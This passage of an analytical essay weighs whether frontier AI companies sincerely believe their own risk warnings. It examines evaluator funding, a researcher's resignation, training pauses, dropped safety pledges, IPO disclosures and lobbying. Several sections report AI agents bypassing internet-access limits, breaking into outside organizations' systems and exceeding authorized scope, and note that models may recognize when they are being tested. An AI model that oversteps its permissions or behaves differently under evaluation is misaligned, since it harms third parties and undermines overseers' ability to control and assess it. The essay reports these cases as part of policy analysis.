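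Few people know enough to examine a frontier model, and many of them learned to do it at a frontier developer. Excluding everyone with friends in the industry might leave a team that was independent but easy to fool. A rule that evaluators can't assess a company where their partner, housemate or former manager works would exclude far fewer people.

SE Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. The arrangement that began in October bears this out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments and that evaluators should own no shares in the company they examine. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on equipment it supplies, and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain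 sensitive findings. There are good reasons to keep some details secret, such as instructions that would help someone attack a computer network. Readers would find this power easier to accept if someone other than Anthropic decided what counted as sensitive.

Anthropic pays its other embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. The American Conservative puts the contract at $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture was Anthropic's business partner before it became an evaluator, so it has more than one reason to please the company.

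Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in established industries. METR refuses company money, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves it reliant on rich donors, and many rich donors in AI safety have invested in Anthropic. A levy on all frontier developers, paid into a fund that a public agency distributed, would avoid both problems. The levy would have to be required by law, because otherwise a company that disliked its evaluator could stop paying.

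## Whether the companies act as if they believed their warnings

Several people have given up money or careers to warn about AI, which is hard to explain unless they believed their warnings. The companies' conduct is less clear evidence of belief. They have paused training and delayed models at some disadvantage to themselves, but they have also dropped promises and are still racing to build the technology they warn about.

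### When an act is evidence of belief

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how people can show through a demanding act what they can't show through words. In his example, employers can use a degree to pick out able workers, even if it taught them nothing useful, provided that less able people would find it too hard to be worth getting. An act can signal a belief in the same way if people who don't hold the belief wouldn't find the act worth doing.

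A pause shows that a company believes its warnings only if the pause would cost the company more than it gained in other ways, such as good publicity or fewer lawsuits. A cynical company would not accept that loss, but a sincere one might, because it also values making a catastrophe less likely. If a pause would cost $300 million in lost sales and bring $100 million in other benefits, a company would pause only if it valued the lower risk at more than $200 million. If the pause would also head off a $300 million lawsuit, the other benefits would rise to $400 million and a cynical company would pause too.

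Carrying on is ambiguous for a similar reason. A sincere company puts a low value on S if it thinks the danger would barely fall were it the only one to stop, so it carries on just as a cynical company would. Outsiders can often estimate C roughly, and most of the arguments below are about B and S.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of its founders' emails public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was almost definitely no. If so, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. This matches what he had published that spring. But he also wanted Musk's support for a new laboratory, and Musk was already known for fearing AI, so the email was a good way to win that support.

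An email from January 2016, which OpenAI published in reply to the lawsuit, is better evidence. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, argued that if AI suddenly began to improve very fast and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous build the unsafe one. He thought OpenAI should therefore share less of its science as it got closer to building AI. Musk agreed. The founders were giving each other this reason four years before they sold access to a model, which counts against the common criticism that safety is an excuse for keeping models closed. Sutskever added that openness helped with recruitment in the meantime, so the founders also had a practical reason to promote it.

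In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk that his plan for the company could give him "unilateral absolute control" over human-level AI. They were risking the support of their largest donor, and Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. They were also bargaining over who would run the company. In private notes from the same year, which came out in the court case, Brockman asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. The founders seem to have both feared the technology and hoped to get rich from it.

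### People who gave something up

Hinton gave up less by leaving Google in 2023 than people often assume. He told the BBC that at 75 it was time to retire, and Google had bought his start-up for $44 million ten years earlier. His statement to the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work is stronger evidence that he believed his warnings, because few scientists would say that for effect.

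Kokotajlo risked much more when he left OpenAI in 2024. The company's exit papers allowed it to cancel shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticise it. Kokotajlo refused, and expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported on the terms that May, OpenAI withdrew them, and he kept his shares. He couldn't have known this when he refused, so his refusal is still strong evidence that he believed what he said. By contrast, Jan Leike, who resigned the same month as joint head of OpenAI's long-term safety team, started work at Anthropic within weeks. His complaint that safety had taken second place to products may be just as sincere, but he probably gave up little by making it.

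A few resignations are much better evidence about the people who resigned than about their colleagues. If one employee in a thousand would leave dramatically for personal reasons, a company with 5,000 employees would have five such departures whether or not its products were dangerous. The people who stay may be unworried, or they may be worried and think they can do more good inside the company.

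### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The thread drew more than 170 million views, and Amodei published his first essay four days later.

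Coxon said that the companies' safety work was inadequate, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He said that researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He had left OpenAI for Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He found the company's safety efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of the *Wall Street Journal*'s first report. He now thinks that no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses people at most tasks unless governments step in or the whole industry slows down.

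That is useful testimony against the claim that the warnings are insincere, because a man who had just accused Anthropic of recklessness had little reason to flatter it. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in the thread, which Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reproduces in part. He said that many executives choose their words in the press to sound sensible, and that he had heard the same people express fear privately. If he is right, these executives understate their fears in public. But he named nobody, so outsiders can't check his account.

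Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. A company trying to advertise its safety work to investors would be unlikely to say this. Malone News, a newsletter that describes the episode as part of a push for regulation, claims Coxon and Hubinger timed their statements together. If so, Hubinger's support was less spontaneous than it looked, but his admissions were just as awkward for Anthropic.

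When Coxon resigned, he gave up a well-paid job and, since he said he was leaving the industry, a career. He also gave up his Anthropic shares, which had not yet vested. *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026) notes that he therefore can't profit if his warnings raise Anthropic's value. But he had worked there only briefly, with accounts ranging from under two months to about four.

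Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI, according to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026). He would gain if new rules protected the largest companies, as Sacks predicts, but lose if they stopped OpenAI from building more powerful models. A loss is more likely because he was asking for a pause.

### Was it staged?

Coxon clearly had help with the publicity. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, which defends Sacks's suspicions, reports that the *Wall Street Journal* published its story at 7:46 p.m. and Coxon posted his thread at 8:04. Somebody must have briefed the newspaper beforehand. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reports that three people who work for AI safety groups reposted the thread within 15 minutes, although Coxon's account had almost no followers. One was Kokotajlo, who told the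 *Los Angeles Times* that he had advised Coxon before the resignation. Townhall adds that Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation in 2022.

The funding for those groups is linked to Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. Amuse on X reports that his Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended 2025 grants of $516,000 to Encode AI, where another of the early reposters works, and more than $2 million to Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. It concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's post.

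Coxon damaged his credibility the day after he resigned, when Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out". He answered, "Not at all." Two weeks later the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that a public relations firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been arranging his interviews. It cited two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on the day he spoke to Baier. The firm's clients include Yudkowsky, but Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that the firm has also represented Timnit Gebru, who thinks talk of extinction is a distraction.

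Coxon told the *Washington Post* that he had not worked with any organization to promote his announcement before he posted it. He said that after posting it, he gathered about ten people in a group chat to spread it. The email fits that account because it dates from the day after his post. The only claim suggesting that the firm was involved earlier is that it had booked Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, for interviews timed to overlap with the resignation. RedState states this as fact, but Pirate Wires' own post, copied to a forum by SmokingJoe (2026) in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, attributes it to a single source. Even on the most generous reading, "not at all" was a misleading answer, because Kokotajlo had advised Coxon.

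But organized publicity isn't evidence of insincerity, because someone who really thinks that AI may kill everyone would also want his warning on the front page and would accept help getting it there. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked for advice, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s profile of him, which Hindustan Times carried as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Nobody has produced evidence that someone else made the decision for him.

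Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long worked towards human-level AI, suspects a longer plan. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) describes Coxon as a committed believer who entered the industry and then chose his moment to speak. Coxon did read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, but the profile also describes how a friend who thought pretraining could be dangerous for the world tried and failed to persuade him to leave it. A former colleague at OpenAI remembers him as a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety. An activist in disguise would probably not have spent three years making the models more capable. Goertzel thinks Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt", so even his account supports the promotion claim rather than the sincerity claim.

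Another complaint is that Coxon revealed nothing. In Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026), a French translation of the All-In podcast, one speaker asks what data or documents he had brought that the public didn't already have. He brought none, and when *WIRED* asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said "No, not yet." This is a good reason not to treat his resignation as new evidence about AI, but it doesn't show that he misrepresented himself. He rejects the label of whistleblower and says he only repeated in public what researchers discuss in private.

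A conspiracy isn't needed to explain the speed of the reaction either. Malone News cites the political scientist John Kingdon, who observed that people often prepare proposals years in advance and bring them out when an event makes politicians receptive. The Los Angeles Times reports that the AI companies saw Coxon's post as an opportunity to present themselves as cautious. They may well have taken advantage of the post, but Anthropic would have been reckless to arrange it, because Coxon had just called the company irresponsible and it was about to sell shares to the public.

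### Pauses and delays

OpenAI twice paused work on its most advanced models in late summer 2026. In August it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September, after an agent bypassed limits on its internet access, OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training, testing and use that involved tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Days later it shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

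A company that didn't fear human extinction might have done all of this. Its agents had broken into other people's computers, which invites lawsuits and investigations, and a model that ignores its limits is a faulty product. The pause was also good publicity. When the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain from their warnings, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the pause. The breadth of the September pause is some evidence of real alarm, because a company that cared only about liability might have stopped only the run that failed. But any careful engineer who didn't know how many other runs had the same flaw would have stopped those too.

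Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped cybersecurity tests by outsiders and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had also broken into outside organizations, so the same doubts apply. In November it went further and delayed pretraining a new model by at least six weeks.

If the new model would have raised Anthropic's revenue by 10%, receiving it six weeks late would cost the company roughly $380 million. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, or about $630 million a week. The true cost is probably higher, because revenue was growing fast and a rival might use the time to win customers for good. However, Anthropic was selling shares that month on its reputation for caution, and it could use chips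 that weren't training a new model to serve paying customers. The delay was inconvenient, but it was too short to show that the company would accept a serious loss.

Amodei's second essay says that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The best-known example is from 2022. Amodei has said that Anthropic had a version of Claude ready that summer, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and held it back partly for fear of starting a race. ChatGPT then became the best-known chatbot. Anthropic, then a small company, also wanted more time for testing, but in hindsight this was probably its most expensive delay. thezvi agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

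### Promises the companies dropped

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, led by Sutskever and Leike, that aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years. *Fortune* reported the following May that the team had never received anything close to that share and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests. Leike said on leaving that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it.

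The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had already secured. If the company's total quadrupled over the next year, the promised amount would be only 5% of it. OpenAI did not deliver even that, so it got good publicity while giving up very little. OpenAI could say that other teams also worked on safety. Still, if it seriously expected to need a solution within four years, it is hard to explain why the people looking for one kept running short of computing power.

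Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing for safety in a sample week in July 2026. Safety research may depend more on people than on computing, so a small share doesn't prove that the company is indifferent. But the share does look small compared with the danger that Amodei describes.

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if it couldn't make its models adequately safe, but it rewrote that policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A promise to pause is good evidence of what a company believes only if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic dropped this one as competition was getting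 fiercer.

The rewrite can also be read more charitably. A cynical company could have kept the promise and declared its safeguards adequate every time. Anthropic instead changed the policy openly and drew criticism it might have avoided. Its reasoning is also consistent with a sincere belief that one company's pause achieves nothing if less careful companies carry on. But outsiders should now put less trust in its other voluntary promises, including the one about embedded evaluators. thezvi welcomed that commitment but found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

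### Why a believer might race

Many critics consider the race the best evidence against the companies, arguing that people who thought a machine might kill everyone would stop building it. But fear could also lead a company to race. Suppose Anthropic believes that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careless rival builds superintelligence first and 7% if Anthropic does. If the rival would win without Anthropic in the race, stopping would raise the chance from 7% to 10%. Altman reasoned this way about Google in 2015.

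But every company can reason this way, and each probably thinks it is the careful one. If their competition leaves less time for safety work and raises the chance of catastrophe to 12% whichever company wins, they would all be better off stopping together, but none would gain by stopping alone. Stanciuc calls this a trap rather than hypocrisy.

The argument for racing is weakest for the company in front, which can slow down somewhat without letting a careless rival win. Karpf says Anthropic is winning the race. If so, Anthropic has less excuse under its own February policy to continue at full speed, and the six-week delay seems to have used very little of its lead.

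thezvi raises another objection. Anthropic says that it must build frontier models in order to show other companies that responsible practices are possible. But as Amodei himself admits, a company can set that example from second place, or from a shared first. Anthropic therefore needs a separate reason for trying to lead. Revenue is an obvious one. Another is that the company may not trust any rival with even a few months in front.

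### Selling shares in a dangerous product

Anthropic went public in November 2026, two months after Amodei called for a slowdown. Its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act largely on its own. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risks in the 335-page prospectus.

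Companies have to be more careful in a prospectus than in an essay. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a prospectus misstates or omits important facts, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. This mostly encourages companies to list more risks, since investors who lose money in an AI disaster could sue over a danger the company left out, but nobody sues because a listed disaster never happened. A lawyer who thought extinction very unlikely might still include it. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

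The law doesn't fully explain the length of Anthropic's list. SpaceX, which owns the frontier developer xAI, sold shares under the same law in June and devoted about 38 of the 277 pages in its filing to risks, half the proportion in Anthropic's. But AI is only part of SpaceX's business, and Anthropic has a reputation for candour to protect.

Some of the admissions are more telling than the word "existential", because they make the product look worse:

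- Models may recognize that someone is testing them, which Anthropic calls "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".
- Models sometimes develop unexpected abilities in training that researchers may not notice until after release.
- Competition pushes the company to keep releasing more capable models, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns AI Could Pose 'Existential Risks to Humanity'*, and the returns on its safety research are uncertain.
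- Anthropic can't guarantee that it will correctly identify which abilities to restrict, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports.
- Models that help to build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect.

Anthropic gives investors much the same warnings it gives senators. A company that warned of danger only to frighten politicians would want to reassure its investors.

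Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that a serious accident with any company's AI could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its business. This warning is compatible with the critics' claim that Anthropic wants regulation for profit. Nearly every prospectus lists new laws as a risk, and a company can fear a harsh law passed in a panic while hoping to profit from a milder one that it helped to write.

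Karpf thinks that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic could have delayed, since it described the confidential draft IPO filing it submitted in June as giving it "the option to go public" (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI also filed a draft that month, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that Altman has since signalled that he won't go ahead while safety risks are mounting. His restraint also has a commercial explanation, since a company that has just stopped training its best models would find it hard to sell shares at a good price.

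Anthropic's founders present the share sale as a step towards reducing the danger. It would be one if the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, because the company needs a great deal of money to stay there. It lost more than $8 billion on its operations in 2025 and has committed to spending about $518 billion on computing in the coming years.

Those commitments will make stopping harder. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its costs are fixed. It warns investors that slower-than-expected growth could raise the risk of default. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic may legally weigh its mission against its shareholders' profits, so its directors could still choose a long pause, but they would have to find a way to pay for the idle chips.

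## What the companies have lobbied for

Most large AI companies, including some that had asked for regulation, have opposed at least one serious safety bill since 2023. OpenAI asked the Senate to require licences, then opposed California's first major safety bill fifteen months later. Anthropic has supported more regulation than its rivals, although it also bargained to weaken that bill.

We would expect companies that want to keep out competitors to support costly rules, those that use safety as cover to oppose any binding rule, and those that believe their own warnings to support rules that bind themselves. None of these predictions covers a company that openly dislikes regulation.

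A company's support for a bill is weak evidence of sincerity if the bill requires only what the company already does. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on a safety plan it would write anyway. A law requiring such plans would add nothing to its costs, but would cost a rival without a plan $10 million a year. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Support is stronger evidence when the bill would make the company spend more or give up control.

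### Two requests to the Senate

In May 2023, Altman proposed an American or global licensing agency, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). In his more cautious written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said the government "should consider" licensing or registration for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". He wanted a broad range of experts and organizations to help write and update the safety standards. Stigler would have looked closely at this proposal, because a company that helps write a standard can steer it towards what it already does.

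Two months later, Amodei asked for more. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he said that new models should have to pass safety tests during training and again before release. He suggested that NIST, the federal agency for measurement standards, oversee the tests. He also wanted strict cybersecurity requirements for companies like his own. He warned that the rules might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and said this might be necessary.

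Amodei admitted that the science of testing was at an early stage, but concluded that the government should fund improvements to it and make tests compulsory in the meantime. A year later Anthropic cited the same weakness to argue against prescriptive rules. Amodei also spoke of mandating tests "for all models", which, read literally, would have burdened small developers too. A critic could fairly cite this as a request for a barrier to entry, though most of his testimony concerned the most powerful models.

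The companies risked little by making either request, because Congress was not about to pass such a law. The requests are about equally consistent with a wish for protection and with sincere fear.

### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

European legislators were already drafting the AI Act, which put its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI. They were considering whether general-purpose models should count as high-risk too. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents that *TIME* had obtained from the European Commission. They show that OpenAI employees met officials in June 2022 and sent them a seven-page paper that September.

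OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk by itself. It asked legislators to drop an amendment covering AI-generated text that people might mistake for human work. It also wanted exemptions for drafting job descriptions or exam questions, and permission to make quick safety updates without a new official assessment. OpenAI described its own precautions at length and called them "industry-leading". Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now read this as "trust us to self-regulate".

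The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 no longer treated general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, and it left out the amendment OpenAI disliked. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so the result can't be credited to OpenAI alone. OpenAI told *TIME* that policymakers had asked for its comments, and that both the technology and the law had changed since it gave them.

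That defence has some force. OpenAI sent its paper before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman's Senate testimony, when few people thought GPT-3 could threaten humanity. But later in the month he testified, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat, but he had asked the Senate for a licensing system while complaining about the only comprehensive AI law that any major legislature was close to passing.

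The final EU AI Act of 2024 put some safety duties on the most powerful general-purpose models. When the Commission published a voluntary code for meeting them in July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### The fight over SB 1047

SB 1047 is a better test, because Altman and Amodei had asked for safety rules and this bill contained some. It would have required the largest developers to write safety plans for catastrophic risks and hire auditors, and made their liability after a disaster depend partly on how good the plans were.

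OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its author, State Senator Scott Wiener. It argued that dangers such as biological weapons were national security matters for the federal government, and that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener answered that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because OpenAI objected to enforcement by a state board and the state's attorney general but not to anything the bill required of developers.

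The letter named three federal bills that OpenAI supported instead. One would have given the federal AI Safety Institute congressional backing, another would have given researchers access to computing power, and the third would have funded AI education. None of them would have required a frontier developer to do anything. Kokotajlo and another former OpenAI employee, William Saunders, wrote to legislators that Altman kept calling for regulation but opposed it once it was proposed.

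Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom on the same day as OpenAI. He said that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain. Anthropic (2024) had earlier said it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. It objected mainly to a new state division that would write detailed guidance and to penalties before any harm had occurred. Legislators then removed the division from the bill and narrowed the power to impose such penalties. Anthropic described the amended bill as halfway between the original and its own version, and still complained of short deadlines for reporting incidents and "overly expansive whistleblower protections".

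Critics can say that Anthropic helped remove the kind of power it now urges Congress to create. An agency that blocks a training run, as Amodei proposed in November 2026, is acting before any harm has occurred. But Anthropic had said in the 2024 letter that prescriptive rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once companies had settled on good practices, and it asked for binding rules 22 months later. A company that invented excuses as it went along would probably not set a date and roughly keep to it. It is less clear that the science had matured, since Anthropic has told investors that models may recognize when someone is testing them.

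Other large companies were more hostile. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that Google opposed SB 1047 unless legislators amended it, and that IBM opposed it outright. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports that a Meta executive complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Meta also warned that the bill would make California a bad place to develop AI, according to ThePrint. Musk, who runs xAI, was the exception and said California should probably pass the bill.

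The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) notes that Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers long letters about the bill that barely mentioned its protections for whistleblowers. Any company that called itself responsible would have found it awkward to attack those protections in public.

Transformer also reports that the investors Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Y Combinator presented SB 1047 as a ploy by the leading AI companies to keep out competitors. But Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener in a letter that "nearly every major developer and investor" was pushing back or worried. These two complaints conflict, because leading companies that wanted the bill as a barrier to competitors would have had little reason to oppose it or worry about it.

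A defender of the barrier theory could say that the companies were holding out for a federal licence, which would be a better barrier than a state law. That is possible, but none of the three federal bills OpenAI backed would have required a licence. Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024.

### Transparency laws and the attempt to block them

When Altman testified in the Senate again in May 2025, he now wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025). He also said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous, though he had proposed something close to that two years earlier. In March, OpenAI had asked the White House to free developers from state AI laws if they joined a voluntary federal partnership.

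Republicans in the House of Representatives then passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to accept it. Amodei argued against it in the *New York Times* and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium.

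States continued to pass AI laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Both are milder than SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked him to let companies meet California's requirements by following the European code or signing an agreement with federal testers. Meta called the law a positive step after he signed it. In June 2025, Anthropic's Jack Clark complained that an early version of the RAISE Act was too broad and could punish small companies for technical mistakes. New York Governor Kathy Hochul cut the fines and removed a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the law when she signed it in December.

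| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | Moratorium on state laws (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Wanted federal or European compliance to count instead | Welcomed it once signed | Had asked for relief from state laws |
| Anthropic | Leaned in favour after amendments | Supported | Criticized a draft, welcomed the final law | Opposed |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | Belonged to trade groups that opposed it | Belonged to trade groups that opposed it | Lobbied for it |
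| Meta | Objected strongly | Called it a positive step once signed | Belonged to a group that opposed it | Lobbied for it |
| a16z | Opposed | Objected to regulating how companies develop AI | Helped fund a campaign against its sponsor | Supported |

What a company says about a law after it is signed proves little, because the company gains nothing by attacking a law it failed to stop. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while Newsom could still have vetoed it, and the endorsement annoyed the White House. But Anthropic already published a safety plan, so the law required little new from it. Its opposition to the moratorium is harder to explain by self-interest, because it left Anthropic exposed to new laws from any of the fifty states.

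### Liability and audits in 2026

In April 2026 *WIRED* reported that OpenAI was supporting an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect AI developers from lawsuits over some of the worst disasters. A developer could escape liability even if its model helped someone kill a hundred people, provided it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill and said that transparency laws should not excuse companies from liability. The bill is a clear example of Yew and Judge's argument, since publishing safety reports would have helped shield developers from liability.

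Illinois and California have since gone beyond transparency. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that Illinois's SB 315 will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. Under SB 813, California will approve and oversee private organizations that check AI risks. An early draft of SB 813 gave developers that passed such a check a defence against some lawsuits. A company might therefore support audits because it wants its models inspected or because it wants the legal protection. Legislators could find out which by offering the audit without the protection.

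Anthropic asked for more than either state required. Amodei wrote in June that transparency laws were no longer enough and that the government should be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. He wanted compulsory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic was again asking for roughly what Amodei had asked the Senate for in 2023.

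### A FINRA for AI

Brokers who deal with the public have to join FINRA, the model for Hassabis's proposal. FINRA can fine its members or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve FINRA's rules and hears appeals from FINRA's decisions. Hassabis's AI body would lack much of this power in its early years, while its reviews were still voluntary.

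Ramzanali and Lenhart make this objection, pointing out that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress as well as industry standards, and that courts have tied its legitimacy to supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission. They also cite Better Markets, a financial reform advocacy group, which found "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that supervision. A similar body for AI, with no agency supervising it, would probably do worse.

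Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a mistake. The praise fits two of the predictions. Companies that want a barrier might like to write the standards their future competitors must meet, and companies that want cover might prefer to be inspected by someone they pay. Hassabis may well be sincere, since he said that the reviews might later become compulsory, but his employer had lobbied for the moratorium on state laws a year earlier.

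### Mandatory rules and a voluntary accord

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety regulation, returning to something like its 2023 position (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, September 2026). Its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and a senator was opening an investigation. OpenAI had reason to want rules because it had seen the danger, and also because a national law might satisfy angry politicians and override stricter state laws.

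Three weeks later, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

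The signatures are weak evidence of what the companies believe. Huang thinks the alarm is overdone, Zuckerberg opposes a national regulator and Amodei wants one, yet all three of their companies signed. A promise that suits all three is unlikely to require much of any of them. It could still be useful if the auditors publish their findings, because a company that ignored them would have to explain why in public.

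On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay a few hours after Amodei published his. They proposed shared limits on how far AI should surpass people, which companies would raise only as they proved that their safeguards worked. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that the proposal gave the government no role and described no means of enforcement. This is odd, because OpenAI had recently called for compulsory rules. Amodei wanted Congress to set minimum standards that states could exceed, but a draft bill Anthropic had privately shown lawmakers would have overridden several kinds of state law.

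### Money for lobbyists and candidates

American companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying the federal government. For 2024, OpenAI reported $1.76 million, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000. Meta reported about $24 million, though much of that was for subjects other than AI. The amounts show that OpenAI and Anthropic were becoming more active, but the forms seldom show which changes to a bill a lobbyist asked for.

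Election spending is easier to interpret, because the groups say what they want. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants one light national framework in place of state laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers are a16z and Brockman, who gave his own money. The committee said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Meta set up separate committees for state elections, and the *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million through them.

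Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, a group led by two former members of Congress, one from each party. The group supports safety rules and opposes overriding state laws unless adequate federal rules replace them. These figures are from early in the campaign, so the election totals are probably higher.

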